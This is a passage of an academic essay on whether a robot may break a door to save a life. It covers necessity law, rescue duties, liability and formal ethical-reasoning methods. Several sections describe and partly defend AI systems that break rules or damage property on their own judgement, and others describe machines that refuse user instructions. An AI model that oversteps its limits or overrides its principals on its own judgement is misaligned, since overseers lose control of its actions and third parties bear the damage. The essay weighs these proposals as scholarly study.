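For an act consequentialist, permission and duty are almost the same. If breaking the door has the best result, leaving it alone is wrong, which explains why Mill could say that stealing might be a duty. But the same reasoning would also require an averagely well-off person to keep giving until further gifts hurt her more than they helped others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Woollard argues that rule consequentialists can avoid such extreme demands without setting a counterintuitive limit on the duty to aid.

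Scanlon proposes a more limited duty, on which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if you can do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. In the office case, the passer-by gives up a few minutes and perhaps bruises her shoulder, while the landlord loses his door. To show that she has a duty to break in, one must therefore argue separately that the landlord must put up with the damage and that her own burden is small. Someone who accepts only the second claim could still say that she must phone for an ambulance and wait.

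Most American states impose no general duty on strangers to rescue each other, and section 3.02 only permits the passer-by to act. By contrast, section 323c of the German Criminal Code punishes a person who fails to help in an accident, common danger or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of her. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison.

The duty does not require anyone to accept a substantial danger to themselves or neglect another important duty, so a father need not leave a toddler alone beside a river to help a stranger. The offence also requires intent, so a person who honestly fails to recognise an emergency does not commit it. In 2017 a court in Essen fined three bank customers who had walked past a pensioner who had collapsed beside the cash machines. They said they had taken him for a homeless man asleep, but the court rejected this defence.

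Section 323c does not mention doors, but if the law of necessity allows the passer-by to break one, she can hardly cite a duty to the landlord as her reason for leaving the visitor on the floor. What a court could expect of her would still depend on how clearly she could see that he was in danger, whether she was strong enough to get in, and perhaps whether she would have to pay for the door. If she did have to pay, she would have stronger grounds to object than a volunteer, because the law had required her to act.

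Since 2017, the same section has also applied to anyone who obstructs a person who is giving or wants to give help. A landlord who knew why the passer-by was at the door and held it shut could go to prison.

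## Whether the permission extends to a robot, and who pays

The law applies to people and companies, so no court could send the delivery robot to prison, whether it broke the door, blocked it or drove past. Asking whether a robot "may" break in therefore means asking whether engineers may build a robot that breaks doors to save lives, and whether an operator may send it out among other people's property.

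Writers give four main answers. Some treat the robot as a tool, which suggests that it may do whatever its operator could lawfully do in person. Others want separate exceptions for robots. A more cautious group wants the robot to keep the rule and ask a human to decide. The fourth answer is that a robot owes more help than a person does, because it has no life to lose. All four depend partly on whether necessity justifies a break-in or only excuses it.

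### An excuse does not help a machine

Canada's Supreme Court excused the freezing alpinist because instinct left him no realistic choice. A delivery robot has no such instinct. Its engineers wrote or trained its software months earlier, with plenty of time to deliberate, and the operator who bought it was under no pressure either. If human frailty is the only ground for leniency, nobody involved can be excused, and a company that programs its robots to break doors is planning to commit wrongs repeatedly.

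The broader version of the excuse, which depends on how much resistance society can fairly expect, might cover an employee who sees the visitor through the robot's camera and tells the robot to push. It does not apply when nobody is watching, because the robot is then following an instruction that someone gave in advance, and society can fairly expect a company to obey the law when it writes its software.

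A justification carries over to a robot more easily because it makes the act lawful. If someone may break a door to escape a fire, a bystander who is in no danger may help him, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether she uses a crowbar or a machine. Necessity can also cover acts planned in advance. In *Re A* (2001), the English Court of Appeal authorised surgeons to separate conjoined twins although the operation would kill the weaker girl, and one of the judges relied expressly on necessity. The case set one life against another, so it offers little guidance on damaging property.

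The wording of some statutes is a greater obstacle. Under the Model Penal Code, the defense depends on whether the person who acted believed that the conduct was necessary. When nobody answers the robot's calls, no human has any belief about this visitor. The robot's software has produced a label and perhaps a probability, which few lawyers would call a belief. A court could instead consider what the engineers believed when they wrote the rule, but their beliefs concerned only situations of this kind. Section 904 of the German Civil Code suits a machine better because its text refers to the danger and the damage. However, it does not make the damage lawful if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

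### The robot as its operator's tool

Bryson (2010) holds that the ethics of robots differ fundamentally from the ethics of other intelligent beings, because robots are products of human culture and intelligence. She was writing about robot companions, but her view suggests that an operator who saw the visitor through the camera and drove the robot into the office door would have the same privilege as a passer-by with a crowbar, and would owe the landlord the same compensation.

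The harder case is a robot that acts while its operator is away. American law has a test for one such device, the spring gun, which fires when an intruder trips a wire. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa confirmed that a landowner may not do with a spring gun what he could not lawfully do if he were present. By analogy, a robot could break a door whenever its operator could lawfully have done so in person. But a spring gun fires whether a burglar or a child trips the wire, and its absent owner cannot correct it. Treating a robot as a tool settles who is responsible for it, but does not show that it can recognise when its operator would be allowed to act.

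Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, approach the problem through consent. People generally prefer a robot to approach them from the front, but they would probably accept a push from behind if it saved them from an oncoming car. Should the robot presume that they would? To answer such questions, Sarathy and colleagues turn to the American law of intentional torts, which covers trespass and interference with goods as well as unwanted touching. Their main categories apply to the office door as follows:

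- **Actual consent:** the landlord answers the phone and agrees.
- **Apparent consent:** he has not agreed, but there is good reason to believe that he has, perhaps because someone who sounds like him answers his phone.
- **Presumed consent:** he has plainly not agreed, but there is good reason to believe that he would if anyone could ask him.
- **Constructive consent:** the law treats him as agreeing, even if he objects, because a reasonable person would agree.

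Presumed consent is typical of emergencies, but Sarathy and colleagues say it places a heavy burden on the person who relies on it, who may have to show, for instance, that the contact was minor and customary. Breaking down a door is neither, so the justification has to come from the danger to the visitor. Constructive consent would cover the case of a landlord who refuses over the phone, but Sarathy and colleagues call it rare and controversial. Their example is a police officer who makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident for safety, but a delivery company has no such authority.

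A landlord who would accept a break-in by a passer-by might not accept one by a robot. He may trust a person's eyes more than a camera, or worry about what the operator's other robots will do to his other buildings. Whether the operator can presume his consent therefore depends partly on how often its robots are right that a break-in is needed.

### Robots that break rules on their own judgement

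Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models*, argue that some AI systems should be able to decide for themselves when to break a rule. They borrow the term "pro-social rule breaking" from Morrison, who studied the behaviour in workplaces. She defined it as deliberately breaking a rule to promote the welfare of one or more of the people affected. In her study, 60 per cent of the reported rule-breaking cases had such motives, which included working more efficiently, helping a colleague and serving a customer better. Borry and Henderson later found that emergency medical workers were likely to depart from their protocols when these did not fit a patient's immediate needs.

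The argument for giving machines the same ability is that designers cannot foresee every situation. If a car may never cross a double white line, it will hit a pedestrian when crossing the line is the only way to avoid him. Designers could add exceptions, but they would always miss some. But a car that broke a rule for every small gain would drive recklessly. Ramanayake and colleagues therefore want the component that enforces the rules to include a process that can challenge them. Repeated challenges to one rule would also suggest to designers that it needs changing.

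One of their examples closely resembles the office case. A care robot cannot tell whether an elderly patient is asleep or unconscious, and checking would invade her privacy. Its designers could let it intrude after ten minutes without movement. Ramanayake and colleagues think fixed conditions like this are inadequate on their own. The example supports them, because ten minutes is too long to wait if the patient's heart has stopped, and a sound sleeper may lie still for longer.

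The comparison with workplaces is less convincing when the rule protects an outsider's property. An employee who bends a company rule to help a customer risks her employer's money, and the employer can dismiss her or change the rule. A landlord can't do either to the robot, and may learn of its judgement only when he finds his door broken. Designers can also state the exception more easily here than for driving, because the usual conditions of necessity fit into a few lines. The harder part is telling whether those conditions are met.

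#### Intelligent disobedience

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command that would put their handler in danger, and robotics researchers call the same behaviour in a machine "intelligent disobedience". Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, apply a five-step method that two of them, Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone, had proposed earlier:

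1. The robot has constant objectives, such as keeping its user safe.
2. It identifies what the user wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the user expects to achieve this.
4. It checks whether the instruction conflicts with its constant objectives.
5. If there is a conflict, it proposes another way to reach the user's goal or refuses the instruction.

In their example, a care-home resident called Mohammed has respiratory problems and depression. He asks the robot to help him relax by fetching a bag that may contain cigarettes, although the home forbids smoking. The robot offers him chewing gum that is already in the room. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants to smoke, declines, and suggests meditation or a talk with a nurse.

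Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment. They also say their method leaves the ethical standards to the designer, assumes the robot and its user share the same values, and gives no explicit guidance when several users have conflicting aims. The last gap is serious at the office door, where the landlord wants the door intact and the visitor needs it open.

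The method is also designed for refusing requests, and a refusal is usually easier to correct than a break-in. If a guide dog wrongly refuses to cross the road, its owner can wait and repeat the command, but a robot that wrongly breaks a door cannot undo the damage. Someone could therefore accept that robots should sometimes refuse an order but deny that they should damage a stranger's property on their own initiative.

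### Handing the decision to a person

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe a robot taxi whose passenger needs to get to a hospital and orders an illegal U-turn. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. In a similar case without an emergency, the passenger argues that the street is empty and nobody is watching, but the taxi refuses because the turn would still be illegal.

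Under their proposal the user could override both refusals. The taxi must give its reasons, and the passenger must understand that the turn breaks the law and accept liability for it. Slavkovik and colleagues start from the assumption that even autonomous machines are first of all tools that extend people's will. They do not let users override every refusal, however:

| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
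|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues do not let a user override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers, unlike the user, cannot consent to the risk. The absent landlord cannot consent either, yet a stranger who accepted liability could apparently order the robot to break his door. Slavkovik and colleagues could reply that money can replace a door but not a worker. This is a good reply, but it makes the override depend on what the user wants to damage, whereas the table puts everything illegal in one category.

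The taxi may also misapply the law. Under section 34 of the German Criminal Code, a driver who speeds to get a critically ill passenger to hospital may be acting lawfully if he puts nobody in particular danger. The same could be true of the U-turn. If the taxi checks the traffic rules without considering the emergency, it may refuse a frightened passenger's lawful request.

A similar problem arises for "law-following AI", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2025 article of that name. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break a broad range of laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. In Germany, where necessity can make the damage lawful, such an agent could break the door. Under the reasoning in *Perka*, which treats necessity only as an excuse, breaking it would still be unlawful, so the agent would have to stay outside even though the visitor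 might die. A human rescuer may not care about this distinction as long as the court does not punish her.

Two leading AI developers have also published rules that favour leaving such decisions to people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs them to point users to emergency services when a life is at risk. Under it, a model that disagrees with its instructions should raise concerns, ask for authorisation or decline, rather than take drastic action on its own. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar models from making themselves enforcers of law or morality. Neither company wrote these passages specifically for robots facing locked doors. For the delivery robot, they clearly support calling an ambulance and the landlord, but give little support for breaking in when nobody answers.

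That silence is the main problem with handing the decision to a person. If the robot always needs approval, a landlord's missed call has the same effect as a refusal, and the visitor may die. The operator can reduce this risk by having staff on duty whenever its robots are out. If it doesn't, its plea of necessity also becomes weaker. An employee on the line might have found a caretaker with a key, so the break-in may have been a last resort only because the operator had saved money on staff.

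### Writing a rule for people nobody has met

Unlike a passer-by deciding about one door, an engineer who writes the robot's rule decides for every door that any of the robots will reach. The engineer doesn't know who will own each door, who will be behind it, or whether such a case will arise.

The rule is easier to defend because the engineer who writes it doesn't know whom it will affect, and so cannot favour a friend or punish a rude landlord. Almost anyone affected could turn out to be either the owner or the person who needs help. Without the rule, a landlord who opposes it would lose its protection if he collapsed in someone else's building. Grotius imagined the first owners of property agreeing to an exception from much the same position.

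An engineer has to decide whether a robot may damage property to save a life, while a court can sometimes avoid the question. A court may excuse a driver's swerve as a reflex, and a prosecutor may drop the case against a well-meaning stranger, without stating a general rule. The engineer has to put some rule into the software and may later have to explain it. Leaving the exception out is also a choice, because the robot will then never break a door, even when someone behind it is clearly dying.

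Robots that run the same software will repeat the same mistakes. If a fleet became known for breaking doors, landlords might install steel shutters, which they would not do after a single break-in at a cabin. An engineer therefore has to compare general policies, as rule consequentialists do, even if she thinks a human rescuer should judge each case by its results.

She may also be the wrong person to choose the policy. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, warns that the owners of automated cars have a strong incentive to put their own safety first. A manufacturer could make its cars excessively self-protective, and the software might be too complex for anyone to prove it. Goodall concludes that if society wants cars to take small risks for other people, it will need regulation, and perhaps testing by the government or the industry. With a public rule, landlords would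 also know what to expect from robots, and elected representatives could settle disagreements that companies would otherwise decide privately.

### Germany's rule for automated cars

The clearest official rule comes from an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister. In 2017 it said that manufacturers must, as far as is technically feasible, program automated cars to accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The guideline requires this rather than just permitting it, so a manufacturer whose car hit a pedestrian to spare a parked van would have failed to follow it.

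Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's report paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. The Act requires each autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. This rule put the commission's ranking of life above property into law. If human lives are at risk whatever the car does, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act does not specify whom the car should then protect, and Kirchmair writes of its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

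If a car can continue its journey only by breaking a traffic rule, however, the Act requires it to put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to allow it. German law therefore lets the car scrape a parked van without human approval to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but requires approval before it crosses a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry.

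The Act does not cover a delivery robot that breaks into a building, and its collision rule is only a partial model for one. A car in an unavoidable collision will cause some harm whatever it does, whereas the robot will damage nothing if it waits. The car only has to detect that a person is in its path, while the robot has to work out whether a person on the floor is ill. The technical supervisor may be a better model for the robot at the office door, because the robot has time to show someone a picture of the visitor, while nobody can consult a supervisor in the last half-second before a crash.

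### A stronger duty for a machine with no life to lose

Section 323c of the German Criminal Code and Scanlon's principle limit what a rescuer must risk or give up. A robot has no life of its own to lose, so it may seem obliged to do more than a person. This idea appears more often as a question or a design choice than as a worked-out argument.

Goodall gives a traffic example. An automated car has stopped in front of a pedestrian crossing, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 miles per hour. The automated car could escape by changing lanes, but the driver would then need 40 feet to stop even on a dry road and might hit a pedestrian on the crossing. If the automated car stays put, it may absorb much of the impact and spare the pedestrian.

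Goodall asks whether the automated car may move and whether the answer changes if it is empty, but he does not answer the second question directly. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue, even on someone who would run no risk. If courts judged the car by the standard for a person, as Goodall assumes, an empty car would have no greater legal duty than an occupied one. The moral duty he describes depends on how the rescuer's loss compares with the danger to the other person, though he notes that nobody has defined the threshold precisely. If the car is empty, the loss is mostly damage to the car.

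Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* describes a robot that Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu designed to keep a human from harm even when doing so endangers the robot. They tested it in a small arena, using a scenario where a human risked falling into a hole. Slavkovik and colleagues likewise think that an autonomous vehicle should sacrifice itself rather than hit a pedestrian.

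#### Crewless ships

Under the law of the sea, a ship's master must help people in danger of being lost, unless this would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. In June 2025 a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, applied this duty to unmanned ships by deciding that they should be able to help people in distress. DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)* (2025) reports that these ships will therefore need a search and rescue plan even with nobody on board.

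The IMO adopted the resulting code in May 2026, with effect from 1 July. It is not yet mandatory, and DNV expected a binding version in 2032 at the earliest. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* states that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even if he is not on board. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that the draft text appears to contradict itself, since it defines autonomous ships as operating without human assistance but also requires human oversight.

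The IMO has not strengthened the duty for crewless ships, but their operators may find it harder to avoid. A master can refuse to enter a storm because his crew might die, but the operator of an empty ship can cite only the danger to the ship.

#### Whose property the robot may spend

In all these examples, the machine puts its owner's property at risk. The landlord's position is different, because a new door costs him the same whether a passer-by or a robot broke the old one. The fact that a robot has no life to lose therefore supports a stronger duty to use its operator's resources, but not more freedom to damage other people's property. The robot should abandon its deliveries, keep sounding its horn, stay until the ambulance arrives, and perhaps wreck its own casing if that would help.

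If the building were on fire, a passer-by could properly refuse to go in, but a robot could try to drag the visitor out. Breaking the door would then be part of a rescue that no person had to attempt, though the damage would still have to meet the ordinary conditions of necessity.

A robot cannot have legal duties, so any duty to help falls on people. An employee who saw the visitor through the camera and let the robot drive on might commit the German offence of failing to help, because stopping the robot and calling an ambulance would take her almost no effort.

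### Who pays for the door

The robot owns nothing, so the landlord has to claim from its operator, its maker or the visitor. His best claim depends on whether the visitor was really in danger.

Suppose that the visitor was dying and the robot worked as its makers intended. If the robot is a tool, the operator takes the place of the human rescuer, who would have to pay under the 1965 Restatement but not on Christie's view. The Robot Report describes a study by the US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, according to which "agency law" may already make employers responsible for injuries that their robots cause. Agency law determines when one person is liable for what another does on his behalf. But an employer's liability normally covers employees' wrongs, and a justified break-in is not a wrong. The landlord would still need a rule requiring compensation for justified damage.

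Now suppose the robot mistook a sleeping cleaner for a dying visitor. Under the Restatement, the operator has to pay even if the mistake was reasonable. If the operator was careless, for instance by ignoring reports of similar mistakes, the landlord can also sue it for negligence. If badly designed software caused the mistake, the landlord may have a claim against the maker.

#### Charging the maker

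*Liability for Robots* proposes that the manufacturer bear the loss when nobody was negligent. It predicts that machine error will cause society far smaller losses than human negligence does, and warns that the wrong liability rule could, in an extreme case, stop the technology from advancing. The proposal is attractive for ordinary accidents because the manufacturer is usually best placed to improve the robot.

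Making the manufacturer pay could discourage justified rescues. It would pay for every door its robots broke, but in most of the United States it would probably owe nothing for the people they failed to rescue. A robot that never broke a door would therefore be the cheapest to sell. Christie's worry about the airline pilot was similar, but the incentive is stronger for a company that makes the choice for thousands of robots at once. A legislator could remove this financial advantage by requiring every manufacturer to include the exception, or by having insurers or a public fund pay for justified damage.

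The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defect, whether or not they were negligent. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. A robot that regularly broke doors because it mistook sleeping cleaners for people in danger might fail this test. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely. This would help a claimant who cannot examine the robot's software.

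However, the directive often won't help the owner of an office building. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A homeowner whose front door the robot broke could rely on it, but the office landlord probably could not. It would help neither of them if the robot had correctly identified an emergency, because a robot that breaks a door to reach a dying man is hard to call defective. They would then have to rely on national rules such as section 904.

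#### Charging the person saved, or the operator first

The visitor gained most from the broken door, but he did not ask for help and may have been unconscious. Slavkovik and colleagues would make a user who overrides a refusal accept liability, but that rule cannot bind a man who gave no order. If his friend had been standing outside and told the robot to push, she would have had to pay for the damage. This seems harsh, and it could make her hesitate when the visitor has only minutes to live.

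The operator is the most practical party to charge first. The landlord can identify it easily, it can insure all its robots in advance, and it decides where to send them and whether anyone answers their calls. German road law similarly makes a car's keeper generally liable for damage the car causes in operation, even if he was not at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. After paying the landlord, the robot's operator could try to recover the money from the maker if a defect caused a false alarm, or from the visitor if the robot saved him. The landlord could have his door repaired without waiting for that dispute to be settled.

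## Ways to build the exception into a machine's reasoning

An engineer who wants a robot to damage property only when a life depends on it must state that exception in a form software can apply. Computer scientists have proposed several forms, and some tested theirs on the case of Hal, a diabetic who needs insulin belonging to Carla, another diabetic, to survive. The methods give different answers about what Hal may do, partly because they require different information about his situation.

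### Ranking life above property

The best-known ranked rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. Under the second, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The laws do not mention property, so a landlord could protect his door only by ordering robots to leave it alone. They would have to ignore that order whenever obeying it might let someone come to harm.

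Under a strict ranking, no amount of a lower value can outweigh even the smallest amount of a higher one. If life ranks above property, the robot at the office building rightly breaks the door when the visitor is plainly dying. But it also breaks the door if there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone inside is ill, because damage to a door cannot outweigh even a tiny improvement in that person's chances. If a caretaker could bring a key in thirty seconds, the robot would still break in, since thirty seconds might matter. It would even have a reason to search every locked building in the city, because somebody in one of them is probably ill. Property would affect its choice only between options that were exactly as safe for people.

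Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, describes a more flexible ranking. The user sorts values into layers, called strata. A value in a higher stratum beats any number of values in lower ones, but values within a stratum can offset each other. Each action scores 1 for a value it promotes, −1 for a value it harms and 0 for a value it does not affect. Hal's two options score as follows:

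| Action | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A "selfish" Hal puts his own life in the top stratum, Carla's in the next and property at the bottom, so he takes the insulin. An "egalitarian" Hal puts both lives in the top stratum. The scores there add up to zero for either action, so he decides on the basis of property and leaves the insulin.

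The egalitarian result depends on crude scoring, because the lives cancel out only if Hal's urgent need and Carla's possible shortage are scored as equally serious. Badea allows fractional scores. If Carla's life scored −0.2 for taking the insulin and 0.2 for leaving it, taking it would score 0.8 in the top stratum and leaving it −0.8, so the egalitarian Hal would take it. He would also take it if Carla did not need insulin, because both of her scores would then be zero. Neither version of Hal can choose to take the insulin and replace it, because the user did not list that action.

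A ranking can also use categories that are too broad. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, rank three legal principles for a self-driving car: protecting citizens' lives, then life in general, then citizens' property. In their example, the car carries a passenger and his dog. The dog counts as both a living thing and property, but the passenger is a citizen, so the software concludes that the car must protect the passenger first. It can also print the rules and the principle behind this conclusion, which would help a manufacturer explain its design to a regulator. However, because the ranking places all life above property, it would also let a robot break into a stranger's house to save a hamster.

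### Arguments that attack one another

Bench-Capon starts by observing that people can accept each other's arguments and still disagree. One person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, while another opposes this because they think enterprise deserves a reward. Each may think the other has a point but rank the two values differently.

In his model, every argument promotes a value, and some arguments attack others. An argument defeats the one it attacks unless the target promotes a higher-ranked value. The software first accepts the arguments that nothing defeats and rejects any that the accepted arguments defeat. It then ignores the rejected arguments and repeats the procedure with the rest.

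Bench-Capon uses six arguments for Hal's case:

| Argument | Value | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|
| **a.** A person may use other people's property to save his own life | Life | b, e |
| **b.** A person who infringes a property right must compensate the owner | Property | c |
| **c.** Nobody should die because he is too poor to pay | Life | d, f |
| **d.** Starvation is no defence to theft, even of food | Property | a |
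| **e.** Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life | Life | b |
| **f.** Nobody may save his own life by endangering someone else's | Life | a |

Argument b attacks argument a because a lets Hal take the insulin without paying, and it attacks argument e because Carla is in no danger if Hal replaces what he took.

Suppose that life ranks above property. The software then reasons as follows:

1. Only b attacks e, and the attack fails because b promotes property. Accept e.
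2. Arguments e and a both promote life, so e defeats a. Reject a.
3. Only a attacked d and f. Accept both.
4. Arguments f and c both promote life, so f defeats c. Reject c.
5. Only c attacked b. Accept b.

If property ranks above life, the attack by c on b fails, so the software accepts b straight away. Argument b then defeats a and e. Without a, nothing defeats d or f, and they defeat c.

The two rankings give different results only for e. Under both, b, d and f are accepted, and a and c are rejected. Bench-Capon takes b to mean that Hal is justified if, and only if, he compensates Carla. He concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before she needs it, and therefore only if he is able to. Ranking life first does not remove this condition, because Carla's life is at stake as well as Hal's.

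Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if the software accepts it under every ranking. The result still depends on which arguments are on the list, so not everyone must accept it. He advises people who dislike a result on where in the network to add an argument that would change it.

#### If Carla does not need the insulin

Bench-Capon next makes Carla a pharmacist who is not diabetic. Hal no longer endangers her, so argument e disappears, and the answer now depends on whether life or property ranks first. If life ranks first, b's attack on a now fails and the software accepts a. Argument a defeats d and f, so nothing defeats c, and c defeats b. Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing. If property ranks first, the software accepts b, d and f as before, and Hal may take the insulin only if he pays.

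The life-first result is too generous. Argument c is about someone too poor to pay, but accepting it means rejecting b entirely, so a rich man would owe Carla nothing either. Leaving out c and e gives a more plausible result for the office building, since the landlord does not need his door to stay alive and a delivery company can afford to replace it. If life ranks first, the software accepts a and b, so the robot may break the door and its operator must pay. If property ranks first, b defeats a, and the robot may break the door only if the operator pays. For an operator that can and will pay, the practical result is the same under both rankings.

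Another version of the pharmacist's case adds uncertainty about the facts. Another diabetic may depend on Carla's stock, which is a reason for Hal not to take any. He could answer that she has plenty, but he cannot know that. Bench-Capon treats factual claims as neutral between values and lets them defeat arguments based on either value. Once Bench-Capon adds Hal's ignorance to the network, b, d and f win under both rankings again, and Hal has to pay.

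The same treatment would cause problems in the office door example, because a robot can never be certain that the person on the floor is not asleep. There would always be an argument from ignorance against the rescue, and the software must accept or reject that argument as a whole. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the person was asleep would therefore block the rescue just as an even chance would.

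### Putting a price on broken rules

Numerical weights avoid this difficulty. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. They gave it four rules, each with a weight:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to yourself | 200 |
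| Do not injure people or let them come to injury | 40,000 |

The robot can suspend a rule for one time step, which incurs a penalty equal to the rule's weight. A penalty shrinks by one per cent for each step it lies in the future. The software chooses the plan with the lowest expected penalty.

In one test, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle dries up after three steps. The penalty for leaving the floor dirty until then is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97, while the penalty for vacuuming the puddle would be 200, so the robot waits.

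In another test, broken glass would damage the robot and injure the person. The person has a 12.5 per cent chance of changing rooms at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it is 200, so the robot cleans up the glass even though this damages it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz then let the robot warn the person, who may be on the phone. There is an 80 per cent chance that the call will still be going on when the robot arrives, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a penalty of 1 at every step, which comes to 100 when discounted by a further one per cent each time. The total of 103.96 is lower than the penalty for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

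This last test shows how a weighted system can meet the last-resort condition without a separate rule for it. The robot damages itself when that is the only way to protect the person, but not when a warning would be enough. This works only if the robot's possible actions include the warning. If an engineer forgot to let a delivery robot call the caretaker, the robot would break doors even when a call would have been enough.

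The weights also determine how likely an injury must be before the robot accepts damage. If the damage is certain and dirty floors are ignored, a robot that gives the landlord's door a weight of 200 would break it whenever the chance of preventing an injury was higher than 200 ÷ 40,000, or 0.5 per cent. Doubling the door's weight would raise this threshold to 1 per cent, while a strict ranking of injury above damage would set it at zero.

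These thresholds make the method better suited than a ranking to deciding whether a robot may break a door. But the cleaning robot damages only itself, whereas a robot that breaks a door damages the property of a landlord who never agreed to how much weight the door should get.

Weights have other consequences that not everyone would accept. Because they add up, the robot would let one person be injured rather than do 201 separate pieces of damage weighted at 200 each. Scanlon would reject this adding up if the damage fell on 201 different owners. The discount is also awkward because an injury a hundred steps away counts for only about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced it to keep the weighted total of violations finite, and they concede that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

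In Kasenberg and Scheutz's system, suspending a rule creates no debt to anyone, because the penalty is only a number in the robot's calculation. But they write their rules in a logic that can express "always" and "at some future time", so an engineer could require that whenever the robot damages a door, the operator later pays for it. This would bring the software closer to Feinberg's view that a justified break-in leaves a debt.

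The method assumes designers know how likely each action is to lead to each result. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of rules, so it can handle four rules but not a full code of property law.

### Planning when the outcome is uncertain

The rankings and arguments leave out the uncertainty in Hal's case. He may survive without the insulin, he may die even if he takes it, and Carla may never need the missing dose. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) assigns probabilities to these possibilities and compares whole plans instead of single actions.

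In their introductory example, Hal's next delivery of insulin is two hours away. During each hour that he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. If he survives the first hour, he can choose again. If he takes Carla's insulin, there are four possible results:

| Result of taking the insulin | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
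| Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The expected value of taking the insulin is 0.15 × −10 + 0.15 × −10 + 0.10 × −20 = −5. If Hal waits for both hours, his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so waiting has an expected value of 0.84 × −10 = −8.4. Waiting for one hour and then taking the insulin if he is still alive has an expected value of 0.6 × −10 + 0.4 × −5 = −8, which is slightly better than waiting for both hours but much worse than taking it at once.

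Kolker and colleagues then add an absolute ban on stealing, under which a plan is wrong if it carries any chance of theft. Only waiting for the delivery satisfies it. Hal waits and probably dies if the ban ranks above expected value, and takes the insulin if the ranking is reversed. The designers may also be unsure which matters more and rank the two equally, in which case the planner needs another way to choose.

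#### Looking back from each outcome

For such cases, Kolker and colleagues adapt the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection. Before choosing, a person imagines looking back on the decision from each possible outcome. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will later have reason to regret the missed chance, but it will have no such reason if it researches the drug and fails, because it took a sensible risk.

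The software turns this idea into a two-part test. An outcome of one plan is open to criticism under a moral theory if another plan could have led to a better outcome under that theory and already had better prospects at the time of the decision. A plan's "non-acceptability" is the total probability of its outcomes that are open to criticism. If an outcome is open to criticism under two theories, its probability counts twice. The software chooses the plan with the lowest total.

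In the two-hour example, suppose that the ban and expected value have equal rank. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because it is open to criticism whenever Hal dies, since taking the insulin had the better expected value. Taking the insulin breaks the ban in every outcome, so its non-acceptability is 1. The planner therefore chooses to wait. Without the ban, taking the insulin would have a non-acceptability of 0.

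#### The larger experiment

Kolker and colleagues also tested the planner on a more detailed version in which Hal's position is much worse. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, rather than in every hour. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and having to wait under arrest. He can leave her a large sum, which has a 70 per cent chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small one, which has a 10 per cent chance. Carla has a 10 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, until Hal replaces it after the delivery.

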